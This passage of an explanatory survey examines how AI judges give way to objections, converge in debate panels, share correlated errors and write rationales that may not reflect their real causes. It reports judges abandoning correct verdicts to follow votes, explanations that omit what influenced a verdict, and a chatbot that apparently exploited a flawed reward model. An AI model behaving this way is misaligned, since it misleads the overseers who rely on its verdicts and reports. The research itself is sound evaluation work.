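|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

In the first row, the advice was right half the time, which is no better than guessing on a two-way question. The model still gave up most answers in which it had less than 77% confidence.

When the first answer was visible, seeing it raised the model's confidence. After a correction for that boost, opposing advice still lowered confidence about twice as much as it should have, but the boost was large enough to leave the model slightly overconfident overall. A judge could therefore have reasonable confidence in its verdict because two errors cancel.

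The researchers also found both biases in Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o. A third model, o1-preview, tended to keep an answer it could see too, but the researchers could not access its scores to compare its confidence with the benchmark. For an auditor, the main lesson is that two second rounds with the same objection are not equivalent if only one includes the judge's first verdict. Meta's judges could see their earlier replies throughout, so their flip rates already reflect whatever protection this gave them.

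### The same argument in a different form

How an objection is presented also affects whether the judge gives way. Kim and Khashabi presented the same opposing arguments either as a follow-up message after the model had answered, or in a new prompt where they set the model's original answer beside the challenger's and asked which was more accurate. On average, the models gave way 56.1% of the time to the follow-up and 43.6% of the time to the side-by-side version. All of the eight models except GPT-4o-mini gave way more often to the follow-up.

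This is consistent with the finding that models stick to answers they can see. Kim and Khashabi showed their models both answers in both conditions and varied whether the opposing answer came as an objection in a conversation.

Rebuttals succeeded more often when they included more reasoning. A formal rebuttal succeeded 24.1% of the time when it gave only the other answer, 43.3% when half of its reasoning was cut, and 56.1% when it included the full argument. The quality of the reasoning also mattered. A separate model scored the reasoning on both sides in a sample of 319 disagreements. On average, successful rebuttals scored slightly higher than the original answers, while failed ones scored lower.

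But the most effective challenge, a blunt statement that the answer should be, say, C, contained no argument and succeeded 84.5% of the time. Kim and Khashabi attribute this to its casual, assertive style. It may also have helped that the blunt statement, unlike the formal rebuttals, didn't tell the model to take its earlier analysis into account. A model could also have read the statement as an instruction to answer C.

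The researchers scored each form by subtracting the rate at which models gave up right answers from the rate at which they gave up wrong ones. The side-by-side comparison scored highest, at 24.6 points, against 21.1 for the full rebuttal and 17.1 for the blunt statement. They recommend presenting a disagreement to the model as an evaluation task in a new session. An appeals process could do the same with a disputed verdict, but it would have to control for the order of the two sides.

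The prospect of the user's approval does not seem to explain why models give way. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested four newer models, again with multiple-choice questions. A false claim from the user had about the same effect whether the models were told that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The models were also more likely to adopt a false claim from an apparently credible source than from the user, and the higher the source's stated accuracy, the more often they followed it.

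Shapira and colleagues conclude that this kind of sycophancy is mostly a fault in a useful process, in which models revise their answers in response to new information but give unsupported claims too much weight. The source of the claim also mattered somewhat, since models were more likely to accept an unsupported claim from the user than from a neutral third party.

### The cost of a judge that never moves

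A judge that ignores objections looks less sycophantic, but it also keeps its mistakes. Shapira and colleagues found this trade-off in practice. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the prompt described the source of the suggestion as trustworthy, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

In half of those questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right. The averages therefore imply that Opus 5 rejected at least 46% of the valid corrections from trustworthy sources, while Sonnet 5 accepted at least 96% of the false ones. Instructions to resist the user's opinion did not solve the problem, because they also made the models less willing to accept corrections from the trustworthy source. The two effects had a correlation of 0.87 for the four newer models.

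Whether Sonnet 5 was wrong to accept the false claims depends on the standard. Shapira and colleagues argue that a change of answer should be judged by the support available at the time, since even good evidence sometimes points to the wrong answer. So a judge can have good reason to switch to a wrong answer, or switch to a right one by luck. An auditor who only counts flips in each direction can't tell which changes were justified.

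*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compares when people and models change their minds. The researchers used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and mark the replies that change their view. They took 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. Eight models played the poster and decided whether each reply would change their view. The models were role-playing rather than grading, and the posters' decisions can't be treated as correct answers, because people can be persuaded by bad arguments.

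The models agreed with the posters only slightly more often than chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5. Every model disagreed with the posters on 41% to 46% of replies, but GLM-4.7 mostly rejected replies that had persuaded the poster, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite mostly accepted replies that had not. The models also gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility, such as expertise or personal experience, and less to purely emotional appeals. People responded better to replies that brought in new material, whereas the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post.

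The researchers then asked the models to act as outside observers and predict the poster's reaction. All eight became more resistant to persuasion. As the poster, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had wrongly accepted 37.6% of all replies and wrongly rejected 8.0%. As an observer, it wrongly accepted 8.6% and wrongly rejected 38.2%. The new role made it much harder to persuade but no better at telling which replies had changed the poster's mind.

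## Do panels converge because of arguments or because of votes?

Judges on a panel usually move towards agreement once they can read one another's verdicts. A debate round shows each judge the others' votes and arguments, and also makes it consider the item again, so the agreement may not come from persuasion alone. An auditor can separate these three influences by rerunning the round with some of them left out.

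### A ladder of matched controls

A matched control is a rerun of the same round on the same items with one part removed or replaced. The table shows four versions of a round in sequence. Each version has to start from the same blind verdicts, because a difference in starting points could be mistaken for an effect of the debate.

| Version of the round | What the judge receives besides the item | What it can show |
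|---|---|---|
| Second look | A request to reconsider | How many verdicts change without any influence from other judges |
| Random votes | Invented votes unrelated to the item | Whether judges follow votes that carry no information |
| Real votes | The other judges' verdicts, without their reasoning | What knowing the votes adds to a second look |
| Full debate | The other judges' verdicts and reasoning | What the reasoning adds to the votes |

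Unless evaluators also take a second look without the debate, every changed verdict would be attributed to the debate. Repeating the original evaluation exactly should be the baseline for all the other conditions, because some verdicts change through noise alone.

Adding reasoning also makes the prompt longer, so the last comparison measures the effect of all the added text, not only of the arguments in it. A rationale also usually reveals the vote behind it, so the effects of the two overlap. Because the ladder adds votes first, this overlap counts as an effect of the votes.

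### Seven judges grade code

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) ran this ladder on a real grading task. Seven judges from seven providers, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Qwen3-max, decided whether each of 600 programs was correct. The reference labels came from running each program against a full set of tests. The judges completed a blind round and then three rounds of debate, in which each judge saw the other six judges' verdicts and up to 400 characters of reasoning from each, without names and in random order.

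Some replies were unreadable, mostly on contested programs, so the next table covers only the 291 programs with readable verdicts in every round. These programs were easier than the rest.

| Round | Panels in full agreement | Verdicts changed since the last round | Majority verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 39.5% | – | 91.8% |
| Debate 1 | 95.2% | 11.8% | 92.4% |
| Debate 2 | 98.6% | 0.7% | 92.4% |
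| Debate 3 | 99.3% | 0.1% | 92.4% |

Nearly all the convergence came in the first round of debate, and it corrected the majority verdict on only two programs. In that round, 96.3% of flips went towards the majority of the votes the judge had seen. Two reruns of the round gave almost the same level of agreement.

Compared with the controls, these figures no longer look like conformity. Shu reran the first round in each of the other versions, and 280 programs had readable verdicts in all of them.

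| Version of the round | Panels in full agreement | Share of full debate's increase |
|---|---|---|
| Blind round | 43.2% | – |
| Second look | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| Random votes | 78.2% | 69.0% |
| Real votes | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Full debate | 93.9% | 100% |

Full debate made the panel unanimous on 142 more programs than the blind round did. A second look alone accounted for 113 of them, real votes added 17, and reasoning added another 12. Most of this panel's convergence therefore needed neither votes nor arguments.

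Seeing the reasoning probably increased agreement slightly. The panel agreed on 18 programs only when it saw the reasoning and on 6 only when it did not, a net gain of 4.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1). Longer excerpts might have persuaded more judges. The contributions of votes and reasoning are too close in size to tell which mattered more.

A second look had a surprisingly large effect. The request to reconsider must have moved the judges in a common direction, because if each judge had randomly redrawn its verdict with the same probabilities, the expected number of unanimous panels would have stayed the same. Perhaps most of the programs were correct, and judges that had reported a bug tended to withdraw the report when asked to look again.

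This also changes what the 96.3% means. A lone dissenter that reconsiders and joins the other six flips towards the majority whether or not it has seen their votes. A large share of the flips in the second look must also have gone towards the majority, or agreement could not have risen so far.

Shu found that 89.5% of flips followed the majority of the random votes, but this is weaker evidence of conformity than it seems. Each random vote had an 82% chance of being "correct", to match the real votes. With six such votes, a majority for "incorrect" comes up only about 1% of the time, so following the majority and switching to "correct" were almost the same thing. Drawing the two verdicts equally often would give a clearer test. The panel did agree less after seeing random votes than after a second look, which suggests that seeing a mixed vote kept some judges from agreeing.

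The judges differed greatly in how often they changed their verdicts. On programs with readable verdicts under both real and random votes, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts in the debate and Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1%. The judges ranked in almost the same order when the votes were random (correlation 0.99). This suggests that how often a judge changes its verdicts depends more on the judge than on the other judges' responses, but seven judges are too few to be sure, and the less accurate ones may have had more verdicts to revise.

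On seven programs, a divided panel became unanimously wrong. In one case, a judge found a real bug in the blind round but accepted the program after seeing the other verdicts, writing, "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation." The judge cited the vote and did not explain why the bug no longer mattered. This is the strongest evidence a transcript can give that votes caused a flip, but a judge may also abandon a correct verdict on a second look, even without seeing the votes. An auditor would have to run that judge several times on that program, with and without the votes, to establish the cause.

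### Five copies of one model answer questions

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a similar ladder without the random votes. Five copies of GPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions instead of grading. The 4,900 questions came from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that covers many academic subjects. The researchers then ran another round on 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, which gave them 5,200 individual answers to follow.

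| Version of the round | Answers changed | Individual answers right, disputed questions | Majority answers right, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind round | – | 36.88% | 76.22% |
| Second look | 36.98% | 42.17% | 77.35% |
| Real votes | 46.85% | 44.48% | 77.18% |
| Full debate | 50.56% | 45.87% | 77.35% |

More than a third of the answers changed when the model took a second look without any information about the other copies. Of the 3,277 answers that did not change on the second look, 960 (29.3%) switched to another copy's answer when the model saw the votes. Hao and colleagues call this strict conformity, whether or not the switch improved the answer. The model corrected a wrong answer in 349 cases, replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 295, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 316.

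The votes increased the total number of changed answers by only 513, far fewer than 960. That increase understates the votes' influence, because 581 answers changed in the second look but stayed the same when the model saw the votes. Shu's judges changed between 10.4% and 11.8% of their verdicts in every version of the round, but they too may have changed different verdicts in each version.

Some of the 960 switches are probably noise. The researchers ran each version only once per answer, so an answer that stayed the same might have changed in another run. In a separate test on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, two identical blind runs gave different answers 22.4% of the time. The wording of the request also mattered. When the model could start from a fixed earlier answer, it changed 8.8% of answers after a neutral request to answer again and 16.7% after an explicit request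 to reconsider.

The other copies' help depended on at least one of them being right. Of the wrong answers that remained after the second look, 49.2% were on questions that no other copy had answered correctly. Where a right answer was available, the model was more likely to adopt it than to give up a right answer of its own. After adjustment for the number of copies that shared its initial answer, the model corrected 33.1% of its wrong answers and abandoned 24.4% of its right ones when it saw only the votes. When it also saw the reasoning, the rates were 40.4% and 32.1%.

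In another experiment, the researchers controlled how many of the other four copies appeared to be right. The model's accuracy rose with that number, from 5.6% with none to 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

The reasoning did not reliably lead to the right answer. It changed 487 answers that had not changed after either the second look or the votes. Of these changes, 146 corrected a wrong answer, 166 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 175 replaced one wrong answer with another.

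Individual answers improved overall, but the majority vote did not. Compared with the second look, full debate corrected the majority on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107, while using 57% more tokens. An instruction to think independently, given to the copies most likely to follow the others, reduced both good and bad switches and had no detectable effect on accuracy. Instructions to resist a user's opinion had similar results in the experiments by Shapira and colleagues.

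### Where the two experiments agree and differ

In both experiments, most of the change occurred without any contact between judges. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, a second look produced 73% as many changed answers as full debate, votes added 20%, and reasoning added 7%. In Shu's experiment, a second look produced 80% of the increase in unanimity, votes 12%, and reasoning 8%. The experiments measured different things, but the order of importance was the same. Debate left the majority's accuracy almost unchanged in Shu's experiment, and no better than after a second look in Hao and colleagues'.

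The researchers draw different conclusions, partly because their panels started from different positions. The majority vote of Shu's judges was already right on about 92% of the programs, so debate had little to correct, and Shu emphasises that it removed disagreement. Hao and colleagues followed only disputed questions, where 63% of the initial answers were wrong, and they emphasise that adopting another copy's answer can be useful. The two findings are compatible because influence from other judges removes dissent whether or not it improves the verdicts, and it helps when right answers are available and the judge can recognise them.

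The percentages probably do not carry over to other panels. In further tests by Hao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers on a second look and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. An auditor therefore has to run the second look with the panel under investigation. The second look also has to be the baseline for any claim that debate improved accuracy. Debate among copies of GPT-4o raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points over the blind vote, but so did a second look.

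### Two theorems with opposite conclusions

Mathematical results on whether debate helps seem to conflict. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, proved that under certain conditions debate leaves a judge's expected belief in the right answer unchanged. Hu and colleagues proved that it amplifies correctness. The conflict comes from how each mathematical model represents a message from another judge.

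Choi and colleagues represent a judge's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The probability that the judge gives an answer is that answer's share of the total. After each round, the judge adds one to an answer's count for every vote it saw for that answer in that round, including its own.

Suppose the right answer has a count of a out of a total of T, so the judge's belief in it is p = a/T. The judge then sees N votes from judges whose average belief is also p. It can expect Np of those votes to be right, which gives

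expected new belief = (a + Np) / (T + N) = (pT + Np) / (T + N) = p

For example, a judge with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one has a belief of 0.6 in the right answer. If five such judges vote, three will be right on average, and the new belief will be (3 + 3)/(5 + 5), which is still 0.6. The belief rises to 0.8 if all five are right and falls to 0.3 if all five are wrong. Debate can therefore move one panel towards the right answer and another away from it, but the average belief over many panels stays the same, a property that makes the belief a martingale.

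The result assumes that a judge's belief matches the average belief of the judges it listens to. This holds if all the judges are identical and see all the votes. In a mixed panel, a weak judge can improve by listening to stronger ones, and a strong judge can get worse. The model also assumes a fixed list of answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that the result need not hold for open-ended writing with continuous quality scores.

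In the model used by Hu and colleagues, each judge estimates which interpretation of the task is right, based on how likely every response would be under each interpretation. The proof assumes that the right interpretation gives the best chance of a right verdict, and that the judges' responses are independent once the interpretation is fixed. It also assumes that at least one response in the blind round fits the right interpretation better than it fits any other interpretation. Under these assumptions, the result of the debate is more likely to be right than the initial majority vote.

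The two models differ mainly in whether a good response carries more weight than a bad one. In Choi and colleagues' model, every vote counts equally, however good the reasoning behind it. In the other model, a response that strongly fits the right interpretation can outweigh several weaker ones. That model also assumes one good initial response, so it leaves out cases where the whole panel starts out wrong, whereas Choi and colleagues average over all cases.

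However, one good response does not seem to be enough. Suppose there are two equally plausible interpretations and seven responses. One response is twice as likely under the right interpretation, and the other six are each twice as likely under the wrong one. The model's updating rule then gives the right interpretation odds of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 1 to 32. The listed assumptions do not appear to rule out this case, so the theorem seems to need a further condition on how misleading the other responses can be.

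Yoa, Sim and colleagues argue in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) that the theorems are compatible because they describe different situations. Debate is neutral if the judges are alike and all influence one another equally, but it helps if something gives right answers an advantage. That advantage could come from confidence scores that tend to be higher for right answers, as *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proposes, or from training judges to criticise what they read, as in *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026). Choi and colleagues created an artificial advantage by preventing models from changing right answers, which raised average accuracy after five rounds from 71% to 83%. This method requires knowing the right answers in advance.

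Real models seem to fall between the two theorems. GPT-4o adopted right answers more readily than wrong ones when both had equal support, so it did more than count votes. But this advantage was too small to improve the majority verdict more than a second look did.

The experiments accompanying the theorems are also mixed. Choi and colleagues tested five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a simple majority vote averaged 76.9% and the best form of debate averaged 73.8%. Only one benchmark resembled grading. In it, the models judged which of two responses was more helpful or harmless, and every method scored between 44% and 54% with both of the small models tested, hardly better than guessing. The study is therefore much stronger evidence about answering questions than about judging.

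Hu and colleagues tested panels of seven copies of the same model, mostly on judging tasks. Debate beat the initial majority vote in 15 of 22 comparisons, lost in six and tied in one. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.8% with Gemini 2.0 Flash on LLMBar, a benchmark for judges, but fell from 81.8% to 74.0% with Llama 3.1 8B on BIG-Bench, a reasoning benchmark. Many of the other differences were within the margin of error. The study also didn't test judges reconsidering their answers alone, so the gains may not have come from the exchange between judges.

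On JudgeBench, another test of judges, most of these panels ended up either all right or all wrong within two rounds. This is consistent with a constant average, since some panels can become all right while others become all wrong.

### How debate can strengthen a bias

Majority voting can amplify a shared bias even without discussion. If each of seven judges independently had a 60% chance of favouring the longer answer, the majority would favour it 71% of the time. Debate can add to the bias because judges may treat one another's biased votes as further evidence.

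*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared four biases in two kinds of panel: answer position, answer length, the presence of written reasoning, and claims about what most people prefer. In debates, the biases increased sharply after the first exchange and stayed high in later rounds. Panels in which a further judge reviewed the others' verdicts were more resistant. Adding a judge corrected for bias helped in debates but made less difference in panels with a reviewing judge.

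*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a similar effect in AI judging and investment advice. Its mathematical model uses ideas from the physics of collective behaviour, where many small interactions can suddenly produce large-scale agreement. In the same way, small biases in individual models can grow until the whole group settles on a biased decision.

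The roles developers give to judges can also introduce a bias. In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a strict judge and a lenient judge discuss scores for Korean essays and English summaries over four rounds. Both judges used the same model, and the final score was the average of their two scores. They repeated this with six models and compared the results with human scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

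| Design | Mean essay score | Typical error, essays | Typical error, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human graders | 3.49 | – | – |
| One neutral judge | 3.35 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| One strict judge | 2.73 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Two neutral judges in debate | 3.25 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Strict and lenient judges in debate | 2.90 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| The same debate with scores hidden | 2.77 | 1.04 | 0.99 |

The strict judge had more influence than the lenient one, as the final scores were well below the midpoint between the scores the two gave alone. On the essays, the error generally increased in the rounds after the first exchange. Song and colleagues attribute most of the damage to the unequal roles rather than to the debate itself, because two neutral judges did nearly as well as one. That is true of the summaries, but on the essays, debate between neutral judges still increased the error from 0.64 to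 0.73.

Hiding the scores adds a comparison that the ladder lacks, because the judges could still read each other's reasoning. On average, they ended up further apart than when they could see the scores, and their error was larger. Here, seeing the scores helped the judges converge in a way that reasoning alone did not. Convergence also brought them somewhat closer to human graders, so following a visible score is not always harmful.

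### How much agreement is worth

Even without a debate, agreement among judges is weaker evidence than it looks if they tend to make the same mistakes. A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The panel has n effective votes if the judges make mistakes independently (ρ = 0), but only one if they always make mistakes on the same items (ρ = 1).

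*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applies this to nine models from seven model families. They did not grade answers but classified how the sentences in 1,000 pairs were related, a task that Li and colleagues also used. The most common human label served as the reference. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18 votes

Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent votes approaches 1/ρ, about 2.6 here, as the panel grows. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected if the judges had been independent. When the judges reasoned step by step before answering, the correlation ρ rose to 0.456 and the panel was equivalent to only 1.94 independent votes. On RewardBench, where the judges compared answers, the panel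 was equivalent to 1.99.

Newer and more accurate judges do not necessarily make more independent mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench. Each judge was right more than 90% of the time, but together they were worth only 1.41 independent votes. In the main test, a panel of ten judges, made by running five smaller open models with two prompts each, was worth about 3.5.

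However, the number of effective votes does not measure accuracy. The three strong judges reached 93.3% by majority vote, compared with 91.5% for a panel of 11 strong and weak judges that was worth 3.83 votes. The average can also hide a group of judges with a common weakness. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated there, the measured correlation could fall even while the majority became less reliable. An auditor should therefore calculate the average and also check which judges make mistakes together.

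Shared tendencies might also help explain why Shu's judges converged when asked to reconsider. If similar models react to that request in similar ways, they can reach the same verdict without communicating. The calculated number of effective votes is even lower after a debate, because judges that always agree make identical mistakes. A long debate can leave a panel with about one effective vote.

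This matters because disagreement in the blind round can be a sign that a verdict is wrong. Across all 600 programs in Shu's experiment, the majority was right on 65.3% of those with a four-to-three vote and 85.5% of the others. In the smaller set that Shu followed through every round, the panel was wrong on 24 programs before the debate, including 16 on which it had been divided. After three rounds it was wrong on 22, and all 22 of those verdicts were unanimous. The debate hardly changed the number of errors, but the votes no longer showed which verdicts were doubtful.

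The loss was smaller than it appears from these numbers, because the panel was also divided on most of the programs it got right. In the smaller set, about 9% of divided verdicts were wrong before the debate, compared with 7% of unanimous ones. A narrow majority was a much better sign of a wrong verdict than disagreement in general, but contested programs were also the most likely to drop out because of unreadable replies.

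Convergence also limits what an outside check can correct. A test result that replaces one judge's vote can change the majority verdict only when the margin is one vote. Shu replaced each judge in turn with the result of running a fifth of the tests on the program. In the blind round, 8 of 2,037 replacements changed the verdict, all corrections, on two programs. After one round of debate, none did. Shu therefore recommends running such checks before any second look or debate. The measured benefit was small, but keeping the blind votes requires nothing extra and preserves the disagreement that later rounds remove.

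## Can a judge's own explanation of its change be trusted?

A judge that changes its verdict usually writes a new rationale too, which an auditor can read without further testing. Sometimes the judge cites an outside influence, as when a dissenter in Shu's experiment cited the majority. Often it mentions only the item being judged, such as an error in answer A. But the error was there in the first round too, so something must have made the judge notice it or give it more weight the second time. That could have been an objection that pointed out the error, or just random variation in the judge's sampling.

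### How to test whether a rationale is faithful

The usual test changes a suspected cause and leaves everything else the same. Suppose an auditor suspects that a judge follows claims about popularity. The auditor runs 100 comparisons with and without a note saying that most people prefer answer B. With the note, 30 verdicts change, compared with 5 on an identical repeat, so the note caused about 25 of the changes. The auditor then reads the 30 new rationales. If only 6 mention the note, at least about three quarters of the changes it caused came with a rationale that left it out.

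A rationale that omits a proven cause is unfaithful, or at best incomplete. A rationale that mentions the note is harder to interpret, because a judge can mention something that didn't affect its verdict. The test also covers only the causes that someone thought to vary.

Such tests go back to two papers from 2023. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right option was always A. Models then leaned towards A on new questions, but their explanations did not mention the pattern. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues altered the written reasoning instead, cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and checked whether the final answer changed. If it didn't, the written steps probably had little to do with the answer, which may have been fixed before the model wrote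 any reasoning.

Reasoning models can leave out what influenced their answers, even though they write at length before answering. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by putting hints in the prompts. When a hint had clearly influenced the answer, the disclosure rate was often below 20%. These early tests used questions with known answers, not grading tasks.

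### What happened when judges saw labels

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) ran a similar test on judges. Five small open models compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they differed little in quality. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92.

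The summaries stayed the same while the labels on them changed:

- In the blind condition, there were no labels.
- With "true" labels, summary 1 carried the label of a language model and summary 2 that of older summarising software.
- With flipped labels, the two labels changed places.
- With placebo labels, the summaries carried official-looking badges that meant nothing.
- In the reveal condition, the judge gave a verdict with flipped labels, then saw the "true" ones and judged again.

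The researchers compared ordinary prompting, in which the judge gave a verdict and a short explanation, with their own method, Proof-Before-Preference. In this method, the judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, supporting each note with quotations. It cannot edit the notes and must base its scores on them alone.

The first three columns of figures in the table show how often each judge preferred summary 1 under ordinary prompting. The last two show how often it changed its verdict after the reveal.

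| Judge | Blind | "True" labels | Flipped labels | Changed after reveal, ordinary prompting | Changed after reveal, locked notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 85% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 78% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 83% | 18% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 15% |

Tapwal and colleagues conclude that the judges revised their verdicts to fit the labels. The labels clearly had an effect, but these figures don't show that the judges simply favoured whichever summary carried the language-model label. All five still mostly chose summary 1 after the labels were flipped, when such a preference would have moved them to summary 2. Mistral and Zephyr chose summary 1 every time with either labelling. If the reveal test started from the same verdicts, every change these two made afterwards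 was away from summary 1, even though they always chose it when they saw the "true" labels from the start.

Another possibility is that the judges took the correction as a sign that their first verdict was wrong. To find out, the researchers would have needed to have the judges look again without new labels.

The lower rates with locked notes are also hard to interpret. In the blind condition, the judges called 82% to 94% of the pairs ties under that method, but never called a tie under ordinary prompting. Ties were mostly the right verdict for these pairs, so the method improved the judging here. But a judge that nearly always answers "tie" has few preferences to revise, and the result may not carry over to pairs with a real difference.

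The researchers also looked at rationales for verdicts that had stayed the same. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between the rationales with and without labels. The average distance was 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they take as evidence of substantial rewriting. But two unrelated embeddings would be about 0.5 apart on this scale, so distances this large between two explanations of the same comparison are surprising and hard to interpret.

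Another measure was whether a rationale's wording was closer to a description of the favoured label or of the other label. It was closer to the favoured one in about 43% of cases for Mistral, 25% to 35% for Llama and at most 10% for the other three judges. A rationale with no leaning would presumably be closer to the favoured one about half the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence that judges can change their explanation without changing their verdict than that the new explanation follows the favoured label.

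The clearest result came from padding one summary with redundant text. Under ordinary prompting, the padding moved only 4–11% of verdicts towards the padded summary, but 30–55% of the rationales had wording that matched the padding. The judges seem to have often praised a feature that did not decide the verdict. Telling the judges to consider the four criteria, without locked notes, raised these figures to 9–14% of verdicts and 48–70% of rationales. With locked notes, padding moved at most 2% of verdicts. All these figures come from single runs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and have no confidence intervals.

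### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, argue that this makes a right verdict weak evidence of sound reasoning. They found that invalid reasoning rarely led to a right answer in mathematics, where the possible answers are almost unlimited, but often did in grading. They compared judges' critiques with those of human experts in HelpSteer3, a collection of response pairs in which people explained their preferences. The rate of right verdicts with flawed critiques was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small model trained as a judge.

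In the same study, models were poor at spotting flawed critiques without help. In a small test of 49 examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro assessed 73% of critiques correctly on its own and 92% when it compared their main points with a human critique. GPT-4o-mini scored 27% and 73%.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the same problem across more models. On HelpSteer3, the share of right verdicts with wrong reasons ranged from 5.6% for Gemini 3 Pro to 59.0% for RRM-32B, a model trained for judging. Turning on reasoning usually lowered the share. It fell from 20.5% to 11.7% for GPT-5 and from 15.7% to 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but rose from 24.9% to 29.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini 3 Pro's score is somewhat suspect because the model also wrote the reference reasons and did the grading.

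A judge's wrong reasons may matter even when its verdicts are right. Lai and colleagues trained two copies of the same chatbot, one with RRM-32B as the generative reward model and the other with Qwen3-14B. The two judges were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3, at 74.7% and 74.1%, but Qwen3-14B gave wrong reasons for only 40.0% of its right verdicts. The chatbot trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse even as its reward rose. The latter may have learned to exploit superficial features that RRM-32B rewarded, but other differences between the judges could also explain the result.

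Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, developed a finer measure, which they call rationale consistency. GPT-5 splits each human explanation into separate points. The judge lists its own reasons before giving a verdict, and another model matches the two lists. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human point, so a single vague remark cannot earn credit for several. For each item, the score is

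matched human points / all human points

and rationale consistency is the average over all items. Partial matches can earn partial credit.

In one of their examples, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. The human expert preferred response B, partly because response A left out the product name and was too long. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. o3's reasons matched three of the expert's four points, including the name and the length. o3-mini's reasons matched none, and instead cited B's emoji and a heading that described it as under 100 characters. Across the whole test, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4 for rationale consistency.

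The researchers call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model that pretends to share its developers' goals during training. Their measure cannot detect pretence because it only compares the judge's reasons with human reasons, and a perfectly faithful rationale can still score low. Perhaps o3-mini really did prefer B for its emoji and heading, in which case its rationale would be a poor justification but an accurate report of the cause. The rationale from o3 could be a good justification for a verdict that had some other cause.

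### Can training make rationales faithful?

A rationale can support its verdict without causing it, because most answers have both strengths and weaknesses and a judge can find a suitable reason for almost any verdict. If a judge leans towards B because B came first in the prompt, it can still mention a real advantage of B. Every statement in its rationale would be true, and the verdict would follow from them, but the judge might have chosen A if A had come first. Checking the rationale against the item would not reveal the effect of the order.

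Training can improve a judge's stated reasons without showing that those reasons caused its verdict. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained judges with a reward that multiplied two scores, one for the right verdict and one for matching human reasons, so a right verdict earned nothing if none of the judge's reasons matched. This raised rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 from 0.25 to 0.37, whereas training on verdicts alone lowered it to 0.21. Verdicts also improved, with the larger of the two judges scoring 82.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 75.7% after training on verdicts alone.

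The researchers also tried rewarding only the reasons, and the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. So a model can learn to produce good reasons that do not determine its verdict. With the combined reward, the judge would lose its reward for such contradictions, but a verdict that agrees with the reasons may still have another cause.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, avoid the need for human reasons. Their method scores a rationale on three qualities:

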